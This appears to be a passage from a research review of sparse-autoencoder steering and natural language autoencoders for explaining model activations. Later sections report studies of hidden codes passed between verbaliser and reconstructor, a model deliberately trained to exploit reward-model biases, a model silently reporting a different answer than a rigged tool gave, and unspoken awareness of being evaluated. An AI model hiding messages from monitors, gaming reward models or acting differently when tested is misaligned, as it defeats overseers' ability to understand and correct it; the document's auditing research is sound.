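Testing whether a latent has the effect its label describes requires changing the latent and observing the model's behavior. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) did this in *AxBench* with 500 labelled latents at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. They also tried to produce the same concepts with methods that don't use an SAE.

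### SAE latents against simple baselines

The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website with descriptions of SAE latents written by language models. For each label, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 72 responses that contained the concept, and collected 72 ordinary responses from the model they planned to steer. The data for one concept cost under a cent, at less than $0.00006 per example.

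Difference in means (DiffMean) is the simplest method that uses these examples. It subtracts the average activation on the ordinary responses from the average on the responses that contain the concept, then steers by adding the resulting direction. A linear probe learns a direction that separates the two groups. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction both to detect the concept and to make the model produce it. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights on the responses that contain the concept. For prompting, another language model writes an instruction telling the model to include the concept.

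The table gives averages over the four layers. Detection is the AUC for distinguishing passages that contain the concept from passages that don't (0.5 is chance). The steering score is the judge's combined rating, which has a maximum of 2.

| Method | Labelled examples per concept | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | 72 | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 144 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
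| DiffMean | 144 | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | None | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best detects the concept | 144 | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 144 | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as the labelled latents. DiffMean led them by much less and beat them on only 59% of concepts, counting ties as half.

The last three rows show that detecting a concept well has little to do with steering well. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to find the latent that best detected each concept, detection improved greatly and steering got slightly worse. The linear probe was among the best detectors in the test but steered worse than the SAE latents, so the problem is not unique to SAEs.

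The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAEs because a wrong label hurts only them. If a latent is labelled "baseball" but responds to scores of any kind, prompting and the trained methods still steer toward baseball, but intervening on the latent may not. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels often describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and they attribute the SAEs' poor result at least partly to this.

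### Latents that detect a concept and latents that produce it

A latent reads from the activation through its encoder and writes to it through its decoder. A label based on activating text describes only what the latent reads. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) therefore distinguishes input features, which mainly detect a pattern in the text, from output features, which have an understandable effect on the model's output.

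To tell them apart, they first multiply a latent's decoder direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into token scores. This gives the 20 tokens that the direction would promote most if it went straight to the output. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they run the model on the neutral opening "In my experience," with the latent strongly amplified, and find the listed token that now ranks highest:

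$$S_{\text{out}} \approx \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

Here *r* is that token's rank, *p* is its probability and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. For a token near the top of the ranking, the factor in brackets is almost 1, so the score is roughly the token's probability. Scoring each latent takes one run of the model and no examples of the concept.

A latent in layer 8 that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it at moderate strength had no recognisable effect, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and its 20 tokens were forms of "hair". At the right strength, the model continued "She saw" with a description of a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess, and at a higher strength it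 repeated "hair".

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents in every layer of both Gemma 2 models. High input scores were typical in the first half of the network, and high output scores were typical in the last third. Few latents had both. Latents in the middle layers mostly scored low on both, which may only mean that they affect the output through later layers. For example, a latent that changes the language of a reply need not directly promote any short list of tokens.

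Arad and colleagues improved steering by discarding latents with an output score below 0.1. In their runs on AxBench's concepts for Gemma 2 9B, this filter raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. LoRA scored 0.602 and 0.580 in the same layers, and prompting scored about 1.07. Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, which is roughly the difference from the SAE scores that Wu and colleagues reported. The filter itself accounts for a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31, so the rest must come from other differences in how the two groups steered.

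Filtering also removes concepts from the test, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all 500. Researchers can use filtering to find which latents are worth using, but it doesn't help those who need one of the discarded concepts.

The output score has also done worse elsewhere. *From Input to Output* (2026) tested an agent that interprets both the text that activates a latent and the effects of steering with it. A judge model used these interpretations to decide which of 500 latents in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B to keep. Averaged over different numbers of latents kept, steering scores with the judge's selection were 30.5% higher than with the output-score filter and 23.2% higher than with no filter. These figures imply that the output-score filter did about 6% worse than keeping all 500 latents.

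### Latents matched to tagged posts

Better labels might also help. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the descriptions written by language models with tags, such as "baseball", that people had given their posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. For each post, they calculated the share of tokens on which a latent was active, and treated a share above some threshold as a prediction that the post had a given tag. They looked for latents whose predictions had high precision and recall, and selected the 50 best matches among tags with at least 50 posts and latents with an output score above 0.001.

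On Gemma 2 9B, latents matched to tags from several of the forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but worse than prompting. Their concept ratings were close to those for prompting, so steering usually produced the concept in the tag. The gap was larger for fluency and for following the instruction.

The claim in the paper's subtitle that SAEs can outperform simple baselines holds for DiffMean but not for prompting, the simplest baseline. The comparison with LoRA is loose because LoRA's scores come from AxBench's concepts. Prompting scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with Neuronpedia's labels, so the tags are probably easier targets, and LoRA might have scored higher with them too.

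Still, easier labels don't explain everything. When Jørgensen and Hansen used the Neuronpedia labels again, the latents they had selected steered better than random ones, even without the output score. Selecting latents by what they detect therefore did help with steering here, unlike in AxBench. This may be because Wu and colleagues had to find a latent for every concept, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the best 50 matches. Their method also favours latents that are active throughout a post on a topic, while AxBench's selection used only a latent's highest value in each passage.

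The method needs a lot of data. Besides the tagged posts, Jørgensen and Hansen generated 400 responses for each latent, 20 at each of 20 steering strengths, and had a judge rate them. They also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well using a public set of SAEs for that model.

Some of the judge's ratings were doubtful. Steering with a latent tagged "spain" made the model write a code comment in Spanish, but the judge gave it zero for the concept. Steering with another, tagged "alcohol", made the model answer that "good evening" in French is "Bonsoir" and then warn the user to drink responsibly. The judge gave that response 1.5 out of 2, though few users would want it. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering an exercise in "controlled damage" and consider it useful mainly for checking labels.

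### Why activation data cannot fix the effect of an edit

Labels, tags and detection scores come from observing when a latent is active. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such evidence generally can't determine what an intervention will do.

Let *H* be the activations on a prompt, *F*(*H*) an output such as the log-probability of the right answer, and Δ(*H*) the edit. The quantity they want is the average first-order effect of the edit, which they call its attribution:

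$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\big]$$

This is the gradient approximation often used for ablation effects, the edit multiplied by the gradient ∇*F*, averaged over prompts.

Suppose a researcher has recorded activations and outputs on natural prompts but has never edited anything. Let *V* contain all the directions in which the recorded activations differ from one another, and let ζ be a direction perpendicular to all of them. Now consider a different function from activations to outputs:

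$$F_{\zeta}(x) = F(x) + \zeta^{\top}(x - x_1)$$

where $x_1$ is one of the recorded activations. For any natural activation *x*, the difference $x - x_1$ lies in *V*, so the added term is zero. The two functions give identical outputs on every natural prompt, and therefore identical correlations, group averages and probe coefficients. But for an edit whose average is $\bar{u}$, the effects under the two functions differ by $\bar{u}^{\top}\zeta$. If $\bar{u}$ has any component outside *V*, some choice of ζ makes the effect any number at all, positive or negative.

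Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and the second is always 0 on natural text. The output might be the first number, the first plus 100 times the second, or the first minus 100 times the second. These three possibilities give the same output on all natural text, but adding 1 to the second number changes the output by 0, 100 or −100, respectively.

This limit applies only to activation data, since anyone with the model's weights can compute the gradient or run the edit. How often edits leave *V* also matters. Guo and colleagues grouped prompts by task, answer and length, and no group used for evaluation had more than eleven prompts. *V* therefore had at most ten dimensions, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside it. With far more text, *V* could fill the whole space, and this argument would no longer apply.

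### Three sources of error in a probe's prediction

Even when an edit stays inside *V*, a probe can mispredict its effect. A probe here is a linear regression of the output on how far the activation extends along a latent's direction. If its slope is 2, it predicts that adding 3 units of the direction will raise the output by 6. Guo and colleagues call this prediction ρ, and show that its error always splits into three parts:

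$$\rho - \alpha = \text{Stein residual} + \text{omitted-variable term} - \text{edit–gradient covariance}$$

The Stein residual arises because a slope fitted across prompts can differ from the model's sensitivity on each prompt. For example, an output might stay near 0 when the score is low, stay near 10 when it is high, and change steeply in between. If natural prompts fall only on the two flat parts, the probe's fitted slope is steep, but slightly changing the score on any of those prompts barely changes the output.

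The omitted-variable term arises when something else varies along with the latent. Suppose two latents always have the same value and only the second affects the output. A probe on the first gets a slope of 1, but steering with the first has no effect. The same error occurs when a probe reads the last token of a prompt and the edit also changes earlier tokens. Absorption and splitting make this error more likely because they spread one concept over several latents.

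The covariance between edit and gradient matters for ablation, where the size of the edit depends on the prompt. Suppose a latent has the value 10 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the rest, and the model's gradient with respect to it is 1 on that one prompt and 0 on the others. The average edit is −1 and the average gradient is 0.1, so multiplying these averages gives an estimated effect of −0.1. The true average effect is −10 × 1/10, or −1. Ordinary steering adds the same vector on every prompt, so the covariance is zero.

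### Tests on four language models

Guo and colleagues tested SAEs for GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on eleven tasks, including naming capitals, completing antonyms and simple addition. They used one set of prompts to pick latents and another to measure effects.

Probe slopes were much larger than the actual effect of steering. For latents chosen by ranking their statistical association with the answer, the first-order effect was typically 2.8–4.6% of the probe's slope. For latents chosen for their large slopes, the slopes were about 130 to 400 times the measured response to a small push. The gradient matched that response almost exactly, as expected, since a gradient is by definition the response to a very small change.

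Ablation is a harder test because it removes the latent's whole contribution. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17–35% for the probe. Random guessing would get 50%. The probe did worse mainly because it reads only the last token. It predicts no change when a latent is inactive there, and Guo and colleagues counted that as a wrong answer. When they instead gave the probe an average over the whole prompt, it rarely predicted zero, but its sign still differed from the gradient's for about half the latents in the Gemma models and a sixth in Llama. The 17–35% figures therefore understate how well a probe can do, though even the improved probe was little use on Gemma.

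The gradient predicted the size of an effect less reliably. Its predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama, but at only 0.60 and 0.57 in the Gemma models.

One of their examples is the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Gemma 2 9B gives the answer "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. The statistical method selected 39 latents for this task. Ablating the top-ranked latent raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent, an edit a quarter of the size, raised it to 0.403, so that latent had been lowering the probability of the right answer. The gradient closely predicted both results.

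This case is only an illustration, because Guo and colleagues found it with a rule that required the latents chosen by gradient to have the larger effect, and no other case qualified. Ablating the same two latents had much smaller effects on the prompt "Most people in Lebanon speak". Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised the probability of "Arabic" from 0.448 to 0.462, and ablating the top-ranked one left it at 0.448.

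Guo and colleagues tested the methods more broadly on 28 combinations of model and task, checking whether each method ranked the latent with the largest steering response first. When they steered by a latent's maximum natural activation, the gradient succeeded in 16 of the 28, the statistical ranking in 3 and the probe slope in 1. Choosing at random would succeed in about 3. At five times that strength, the gradient succeeded in only 5, because the model's response was no longer linear. This limits the gradient's usefulness, since steering often needs large edits.

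When ablated together on new prompts, the latents chosen by gradient also had larger effects than those chosen by correlation or probe slope in all 28 combinations. They had larger effects than those chosen by the statistical ranking in 23 of the 28, though that difference could be due to chance. However, a larger effect on one answer's probability is not necessarily the intended effect. Choosing latents by gradient also requires a researcher to specify in advance which output matters, which is easy for an answer such as "Turkish" but harder for a behaviour such as writing about baseball.

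### Side effects of steering

An edit can produce the intended behaviour and still worsen the model's performance on other tasks. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) amplified latents involved in refusing harmful requests. The model became better at resisting attempts to bypass its safety training, in both single messages and longer conversations. It also scored lower on a range of general benchmarks, including on safe inputs with no apparent connection to refusal.

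O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal may be entangled with the model's general abilities. Another possibility is that any strong edit does damage. In AxBench, stronger steering made models worse at following instructions, regardless of which method supplied the direction. Researchers could test for entanglement by comparing the refusal latents with other directions that give the same protection.

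In June 2026, Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asked whether researchers could predict side effects before steering. Duan steered with 300 latents in each of four models and measured two things. Stability is how consistent the change in the model's token scores is from one context to another:

$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\cos(\Delta_i, \bar{\Delta})\big|$$

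where $\Delta_i$ is the change in context *i* and $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change. Collateral spread is the number of latents in a later layer that shift noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the output.

Duan then predicted both from properties measurable without steering, such as how similar a latent's direction is to those of other latents, which latents are active alongside it, and how strongly its direction acts on the output tokens. For latents left out of the fitting, the predictions had rank correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 with the number of later latents that shifted, and with a version of stability that keeps the sign of each cosine, so opposite effects lower the score. On average across Duan's measures, these predictions were better in every model than those based on how often or how strongly a latent is active. But stability in Gemma 2 2B was almost unpredictable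 when calculated with the absolute values in the formula above, with a correlation of 0.03. The best predictor also differed between models. It was overlap with other latents' directions for GPT-2 small, and the direct effect on output tokens for collateral spread in Llama.

As a practical test, Duan ranked unseen latents by predicted cleanliness and steered with the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. Differences labeled "not significant" could easily be due to chance.

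| Model | Stability, clean and messy groups | Collateral spread, clean and messy groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 and 0.538 | 3.49 and 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 and 0.803 | 0.68 and 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 and 0.214 (not significant) | 0.43 and 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 and 0.212 (not significant) | 0.21 and 0.28 |

Screening helped on both measures only in GPT-2 small. In the two larger models, stability was about 0.2 even for the supposedly clean latents, so their effects varied widely between contexts. Duan's edits were also small, adding one unit of a latent's direction, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen set latents to values of 100 to 575 in Gemma 2 9B. Side effects that are predictable for small edits may not be predictable for edits that large.

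### Effects that change with the context

A latent's function can make its effects inconsistent across prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (July 2026) separates value-like latents, which carry a fixed piece of information such as a country, from pointer-like latents, which support an operation such as copying an earlier word. Removing a latent that helps the model copy should lower the score of the word being copied, which may be "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so no single direction in the output describes both effects.

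The researchers used three SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 latents. To find pointer-like latents, they looked for those active on at least 90% of examples in tasks such as copying a random word or applying an invented rule. In one task, the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to groups of words and the model has to give the right label. On examples the model had answered correctly, removing nine of these latents from the TopK SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other latents with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

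They then removed one latent at a time and compared the changes in token scores across contexts. Only three of 239 pointer-like latents consistently changed the output in one direction, counting a latent once for each task in which it appeared. For value-like latents, taken from the test that makes the model place Paris in Japan, the counts were 5 of 7,715 in the ReLU SAE, 14 of 1,167 in the TopK SAE and 6 of 1,750 in the Matryoshka SAE. Between 14% and 36% of the value-like latents, depending on the SAE, had effects confined to a few directions.

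These numbers come from one layer of one small model, and they depend on strict thresholds and on at most 64 contexts per latent. For many latents, no pattern met the criteria. But the results do show that steering success and causal validity don't always occur together. For example, a latent labelled "copies the earlier word" can be causally valid, because removing it stops the copying, and still be useless for steering towards any particular word.

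### Poor choices or an unfaithful SAE

A labelled latent may fail to steer the model because the SAE represents the model inaccurately, or because the researcher picked the wrong layer, strength or latent. Arad et al. and Jørgensen and Hansen both argue that poor selection explains much of AxBench's result.

The choice of layer does not convincingly explain the low SAE steering scores in AxBench. Two of its four layers are in the first half of the network, where Arad and colleagues found mostly latents that detect, yet SAE steering did slightly better there (average scores of 0.177 and 0.191) than in the later layers (0.151 and 0.140). ReFT-r1 steered well at the same four layers by adding a single direction.

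Steering strength doesn't explain much either. Wu and colleagues report that for AxBench they tried 14 strengths and chose the best for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen write that it used one strength for all latents. The best strength could have fallen between two of those tested, or the five instructions used to choose it could have been too few, but the other steering methods had the same problems.

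The choice of latent matters more. Selecting latents by their effects, or by a close match to human tags, raised scores considerably on Gemma 2 9B. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour were not the best at producing it, across several tasks and steering methods. Other latents with directions close to a probe's steered about as well, which suggests that the SAE had split one concept among several latents. If so, weak steering is partly due to the SAE, because even the best single latent covers only part of the concept.

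The reply is therefore partly convincing, but it also implies that a clear label is not enough to identify a latent that steers well. ReFT-r1's success at the same layers does not prove that the SAEs are unfaithful either. Wu and colleagues trained that direction to steer, and a latent could match the model's own representation of a concept exactly and still steer less well than a direction trained to do so. A fairer test would search the whole SAE for the latents that best produce each concept, alone and in small groups, and compare them with a direction trained at the same layer on the same examples. If nothing in the SAE came close, poor selection would no longer be an adequate explanation for its weaker steering. Jørgensen and Hansen's failure with Llama might be such a case, but they tested too few alternatives to tell.

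## Explanations written in plain language

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) pass text between two language models, and that text is itself the explanation, so they don't need the separate labelling step that latents do. Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs on three Claude models (Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6) and several open models. Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed a closely related method.

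### How an NLA works

An NLA has two parts, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. The activation replaces the embedding of a placeholder token in that prompt. The verbaliser then writes four or five snippets of text. The reconstructor, which is cut off after the layer that the activation came from, reads this text, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its final state into a reconstructed activation.

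If *x* is the activation, *z* the text and *R* the reconstructor, training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x - R(z)\rVert^2$$

The researchers scale every activation to length one, so the text doesn't have to convey how large the activation was.

Training begins with a warm start, because an ordinary copy of the target model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages cut off at a random point and lists the features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write Claude's summary from the activation at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor learns to produce that activation from the summary. Claude sees the passage but not the activation, so its summaries are guesses about what the target model represents. After the warm start, the NLA typically explains 30–40% of the variance in the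 activations.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn high rewards. For the open models, the verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation, and training favours those that let the reconstructor reproduce the activation most closely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the latest explanations.

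A KL penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from the way it wrote after the warm start. In simplified form, the verbaliser is trained to maximise

$$-\lVert x - R(z)\rVert^2 - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(V \,\Vert\, V_0)$$

where *V* is the verbaliser's current distribution over next tokens, $V_0$ is its distribution after the warm start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe this as a trade-off between the reconstruction reward and staying close to the initial writing style.

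The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning raised the figure from 38% to 71% in a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

### Where the readability comes from

The reconstruction loss would be just as low if the two models passed information in strings of meaningless tokens. An NLA's explanations are readable because of the warm start and the KL penalty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added the warm start because, in some early runs without it, the text became garbled even as variance explained increased. These were development runs and not a controlled comparison, but they show that better reconstruction does not by itself produce readable text.

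The constraint also affects the content of the explanations. Throughout training, the verbaliser keeps the warm start's format of short paragraphs with topic headings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that asking Claude to imagine a language model's internal processing introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. The KL penalty measures only how likely the text is under the earlier verbaliser. If that verbaliser would have been about equally likely to name either of two Korean kings, the penalty is about the same for the wrong name as for the right one.

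Even with both constraints in place, writing quality fell steadily during reinforcement learning. Some of this decline may have been avoidable. The reward used the logarithm of the reconstruction error because a few unusually large activations in Gemma 3 27B caused very large errors. Scaling all activations to the same length later made the logarithm unnecessary for this purpose. In informal experiments, removing it gave substantially better writing and coherence at the same variance explained, so NLAs with the same reconstruction fidelity can differ considerably in readability. But training was slower, and scores on tests involving the model's written reasoning were slightly lower.

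The explanations became more informative as training went on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests in which they could predict what an activation should contain, and scores generally rose in all three Claude models. Some gains were small. The Opus 4.6 NLA, for example, improved only from 83% to 86% on a classification test. It had the lowest variance explained of the three but the best scores on four of the five tests. The target models differ too much for a clean comparison, but variance explained is evidently not enough to rank NLAs for different models.

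### False claims about the text

NLA explanations often contain false statements about the text the target model has processed. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA generated the name of a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during reinforcement learning.

To study these errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each explanation into claims and check them against the text. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the subject. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the explanations of several nearby tokens. The researchers therefore recommend looking for recurring themes in the explanations rather than relying on individual details.

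Reconstruction error is a weak guide to which claims in an explanation are false. Deleting a true claim increased the error more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. Deleting a false claim related to the text also increased the error more than deleting an unrelated false claim. A false claim can still help the reconstructor if it is about roughly the right subject.

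These checks work only for claims about the text. If an explanation says that the model is planning a rhyme or suspects it is being tested, there is no passage to compare it with.

### Tests for hidden codes

The verbaliser and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a code that other readers would miss. An explanation might seem to be about cooking while its punctuation or word order carries other information to the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing explanations before passing them to the reconstructor, which should destroy any information that depends on the exact wording.

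Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their bullet points and translating them into French lowered variance explained only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Summarising an explanation in two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, lowered it much more. But these two edits also remove ordinary information, so the larger drop is not clear evidence that the explanations contain a code.

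Tests of released NLAs for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B point the same way. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, scaled reconstruction scores so that 0 is the level expected from an unrelated activation and 1 is perfect. The original explanations scored 0.84. After various changes, they kept the following shares of that score:

| Change to the explanation | Share of score kept |
|---|---|
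| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Mask function words, such as "the" | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Mask content words | 4% |

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, had a separate language model rewrite the explanations. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as replacing the explanation with one from a different conversation, while shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far. About 5% of the rewrites moved it more than 25% as far, even though a judge model rated their meaning as unchanged. These rewrites could not be identified from the text.

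A paraphrase test can miss a code that uses false statements. Suppose a verbaliser always writes "mirror" when the activation represents a compass, and the reconstructor has learned to treat "mirror" as "compass". A good paraphrase still mentions a mirror, so the reconstructor can still decode it as a compass.

Dingeto found such codes in small models trained on artificial stories whose contents were known exactly. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the explanation put her at a market with a mirror. Changing either false detail made the reconstruction worse, so the reconstructor depended on both. Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs. To check that the codes were private to the verbaliser and its reconstructor, Dingeto passed the explanations to a second reconstructor that had never trained with the verbaliser. The share of coded details that affected the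 reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true details still affected it.

There is no comparable evidence of such codes in the Claude NLAs, and templates with a few fixed slots may make the codes unusually easy to learn. Still, the results show why a test for hidden codes should include an independent reconstructor and check whether the claims are true. Denamganaï describes a related test by Audrey Anurin, who gave explanations written for one model to a different model's reconstructor. The explanations were still usable, but reconstruction worsened by the equivalent of about 20–60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Some of that improvement may be specific to the pair that trained together, though differences between the target models could also contribute.

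### Steering with edited explanations

An NLA can also turn a change in wording into a change in an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 usually ended the next line with "rabbit". The NLA's explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme before starting the next line.

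The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words such as "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the original activation:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\lVert x\rVert\,\frac{R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z)}{\lVert R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z)\rVert}$$

At steering strengths (α) of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". But steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

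Direct patching replaces the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited explanation, scaled to the activation's original length. This discards whatever the NLA did not reconstruct, which is 20–40% of the variance in these NLAs. Direct patching did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. Steering keeps the original activation, including everything the explanation left out, and errors common to the two reconstructions cancel.

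Poor reconstruction may not be the only reason for the failure. Direct patching consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5 when the researchers used an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning, so the Opus NLA may have been at the wrong layer. The researchers also suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens.

The edit contained the word "mouse", so it might have made that word more likely without changing any plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt showed a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited explanations to describe even numbers as penalised instead of rewarded, and steered the model at a single token in the system prompt. This produced more odd answers than a random steering vector did, and every answer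 was still a number.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captures a belief that influences the choice of number. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. This would show that the edited state affects the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

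Both experiments test the reconstructor more directly than the verbaliser. If the reconstructor is good at turning text into activations, a description written by someone who had never seen the activation might produce a similar steering vector. Comparing the two vectors would show how much the NLA's explanation contributes. Editing explanations is a promising way to steer a model, but successful steering doesn't establish that the rest of the explanation is true.

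### Use in audits

Researchers have used NLAs to form hypotheses that they can check in other ways. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA's explanations referred to Russian long before the model replied in Russian, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

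In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's explanations suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. In both cases, most of the evidence for the conclusion came from outside the NLA.

A larger test used a version of Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the models that score responses during training. For example, it had learned that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. An auditing agent, another language model with various tools, had to discover why the model behaved this way. Agents with an NLA could find the cause without access to the training data, which agents with earlier tools could not reliably do. SAEs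 trained on the same general data did not reliably help. Their latents could reveal a preference for chocolate but not the idea of exploiting reward models.

This is good evidence that NLAs are useful in practice, but it has some limits. The NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it started with the same information about the supposed biases. Explanations from an NLA for a later layer did not mention reward models. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained documents about the biases, did well without an NLA and no better with one. NLAs mainly helped agents connect the strange behaviours they found to a common cause, and did not significantly increase the number they found.

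Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for signs that a model recognises a test without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 explanations referred to an evaluation. By this measure, 4% of ordinary coding transcripts showed awareness. The figure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the figure, and steering the model towards or away from a representation of being tested raised or lowered it, as expected.

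Šekrst and Geld object that these changes would also affect a state that represented only how artificial a prompt looked. The NLA may therefore detect a real difference between tests and ordinary use but wrongly describe it as a belief about being tested. The rates also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample, so they don't estimate how often the model believes it is in a test. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected awareness of being tested less often than the model expressed it in writing.

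### Good reconstructions from false explanations

The case studies show that explanations can be useful, but the reconstruction score doesn't show that they are true. Denamganaï summarises a direct test of this by Zhang and Turner (2026), who trained two NLAs on Qwen 2.5 7B. The only difference was that one used ordinary explanations in its warm start and the other used deliberately implausible ones. A judge model then assessed how many of the NLAs' claims were plausible, given the text and general knowledge.

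| Warm start | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary explanations | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Implausible explanations | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning also reduced the share of plausible claims in the ordinary NLA by almost two-thirds. A reconstructor can work from false statements if they follow a pattern. For example, if a verbaliser always described recipes as texts about medieval sailing and football reports as texts about tax law, the reconstructor could learn to tell recipes from football reports.

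Zhang and Turner's result is strong evidence against treating variance explained as a measure of truth. It is weaker evidence about NLAs for the most capable models, because the target model had only seven billion parameters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs rather than a steep rise. The two studies used different target models, training and judges, and it isn't clear which of these explains the different trends. Zhang and Turner's result also depends on the judge's ratings, and Denamganaï notes that the validity of those ratings hasn't been examined.

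Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests only whether an explanation contains enough information to identify the activation. A library's shelf number identifies a book without describing its contents. They think an NLA explanation needs an independent test, such as an intervention whose result could prove it wrong.

Denamganaï tested whether explanations that identify an activation also describe it correctly, using a released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B. For each of 40 conversations, the reconstructor turned several candidate explanations into activations, which were compared with the real activation. The NLA's own explanation gave a closer match than explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it gave a closer match than versions with one claim changed to something false only 60.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 47% to 73%), where chance is 50%.

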